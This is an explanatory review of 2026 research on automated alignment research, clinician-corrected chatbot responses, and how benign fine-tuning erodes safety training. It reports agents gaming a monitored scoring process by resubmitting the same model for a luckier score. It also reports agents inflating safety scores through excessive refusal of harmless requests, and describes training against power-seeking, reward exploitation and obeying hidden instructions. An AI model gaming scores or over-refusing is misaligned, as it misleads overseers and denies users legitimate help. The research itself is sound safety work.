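Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct a whole class of unsafe behaviour. For each of ten failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods and trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. Benchmarks took the place of an expert. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five of them by the share of the safety gap it had closed:

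$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another, it scored 40 per cent, and if it left any benchmark unimproved, it scored zero. The agents had no access to the held-out benchmarks.

| Failure | Gap closed | Held-out test |
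|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Longer conversations with repeated pressure |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Seeking power | 41% | New text adventure games |
| Revealing private information | 57% | A regulation left out of the scored tests |
| Treating demographic groups differently | 60% | New occupations in two-person scenes |
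| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new kind of disguise |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Chen and colleagues used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, then tested those they chose with Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates situations to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

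Whether improvements carried over to other tests depended on having several benchmarks. When a team worked on hidden instructions with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0 and −11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three teams that each used a single benchmark for disguised harmful requests also saw almost no average change on tests they hadn't optimised for. Although each benchmark contained many different cases, these methods were local patches for the benchmark they were developed on.

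Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing better audit results. In the deception experiment, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the Petri audit, on a scale where 10 is worst. One of the methods ranked lowest on the benchmark scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they don't claim a general pattern.

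More than half of the proposed methods used matched pairs of examples that differed only in the feature that mattered. One method paired false statements with otherwise identical true ones, so that the model would learn to correct only the false ones. The hospital could do the same with two almost identical calls, one from a patient and one from a stranger.

Scores for following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but probably not all ten. The check on general abilities still passed these methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

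Refusing more requests was another easy way to improve safety scores. In a week-long experiment, agents tried to correct ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best accepted method scored 21.6. A rejected method scored 48.0 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. For an agent that has to raise safety scores, making the model less helpful may be the nearest unblocked strategy.

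In the same experiment, fixing some kinds of unsafe behaviour rarely made others much worse. Of 340 scored attempts, 116 improved all ten kinds of behaviour measured. Scores for help with harmful tasks got worse in 135 attempts, but only two attempts caused a statistically clear decline in any of the ten. This is some evidence that corrections don't lead to endless patching, although the tests couldn't detect behaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

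### The comparison with human researchers

The study also included 30 training ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic says it views this "less as a direct comparison" because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method works.

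Averages also exaggerate the difference. On deception, the automated researchers closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the human proposals. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The human researchers proposed training methods rather than correcting individual outputs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of expert corrections.

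In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. This closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the agents had used the same audit to choose the winning method, so the result needs an independent test.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that if agents optimise their work to pass human review, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. An expert who corrects every error she can find may face the same problem.

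### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped correct the model's responses in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in each area and had outside experts review its definitions. Clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's answers and rated answers from different models.

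The figures are OpenAI's own. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

| Area | Fewer undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Automated score, August | Automated score, October | Estimated fall in undesired answers in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
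| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

The automated scores imply that undesired answers fell by 61 to 94 per cent. The clinicians, who rated more than 1,800 responses in total, found smaller reductions. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because they use different older models for comparison, but the clinicians' ratings are better evidence of what experts thought of the answers.

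According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly and used other models to grade the answers. Such tests can overstate a new model's improvement, as can the test of Mistral Large on tasks it had failed without memory. The tests for actual use are hard to interpret for another reason, which is that OpenAI also introduced other safeguards, such as sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

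A score of 92 per cent measures how well the answers follow OpenAI's guides, as judged by an automated grader. It can't mean that nearly any clinician would approve 92 per cent of the answers, because clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test conversations out of training, so we can't tell from its figures whether the improvement extends beyond the corrected conversations. Scores improved in eight of the nine other categories of forbidden content and fell from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent in the ninth, extremism. On a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent.

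In a later update, OpenAI described "safety summaries" for conversations about self-harm or harm to others, where the risk may become clear only over time. In internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. This is evidence about side effects, but it doesn't measure how well the summaries work in dangerous conversations.

### How harmless training undoes a safety correction

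A safety correction that works when a model is released can disappear after an update unrelated to safety. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains this with two forces. The driving force depends on whether the new training examples resemble the model's safe or unsafe answers. The rebound force pushes the model away from whatever it currently does most.

The rebound occurs because supervised fine-tuning makes the target answer more likely and the model's other answers less likely. If the model nearly always refuses harmful requests in the same words, those words can lose the most probability. When the new examples contain nothing like a refusal, nothing in the training offsets that loss.

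Let $s$ be the probability of a safe answer. Among safe answers, let $a_i$ be the probability that the next token is $i$, and let $b_i$ be the same for unsafe answers. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force is

$$-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2.$$

Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests, always with the same first token, and its unsafe answers begin with ten other tokens equally often. The force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If the refusals began with five different tokens equally often, the force would be $-0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.17$, about a fifth as strong. Safety corrections may therefore last longer if the expert words them in different ways.

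This version exaggerates the danger because it assumes that training on a harmless prompt affects harmful prompts as strongly as it affects the harmless prompt. The full theory weights the effect by how strongly the two prompts' gradients interact. It assumes that the pattern of these interactions stays fairly stable during training and covers only small updates.

The theory also predicts that a model will relearn a lost safety correction faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues report both the reversal and the faster relearning in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the emotional tone of text, with another model judging the answers. The hospital could therefore repeat its safety corrections briefly after each update, rather than in full.

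### Which harmless examples do the damage

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that cause the loss. They started with about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, calculated the gradient for each, and trained models on different fifths of the collection. The table shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

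| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Fifth with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random fifth | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Fifth with gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were often questions with very short answers, whereas the models normally give longer ones. Their content was harmless, but the difference in format caused a large change in the weights. Limiting the size of each update helped much less than leaving these examples out.

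Bach and colleagues then trained each of three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. After ordinary training, attacks succeeded on average in 36.7 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5, 44.2 for LLaMA-3.1 and 16.6 for Qwen3. Training only on the middle-gradient examples lowered these rates to 10.2, 18.3 and 6.0 per cent. Training on a random fifth of the examples lowered them to 31.1, 31.9 and 11.8 per cent, so using fewer examples explains part of the improvement. The scores varied widely between stages, and no experts took part.

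The same method reduced total interference between ordinary tasks on Qwen3 from −37.1 to −8.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from medical training, which lowered mathematics performance by 2.5 points instead of 32.5. These figures measure the loss of ordinary skills, not safety, and the other two models lost little skill with either kind of training.

Filtering examples by gradient size could remove the corrections an expert wants the model to learn, because a correction differs from the model's own answer and so may well have a large gradient. In these tests, the fifth of examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well. An engineer could keep the expert's lesson and have the model rewrite it in its usual style, which should reduce the part of the gradient that comes from format. Bach and colleagues didn't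 test this on corrections.
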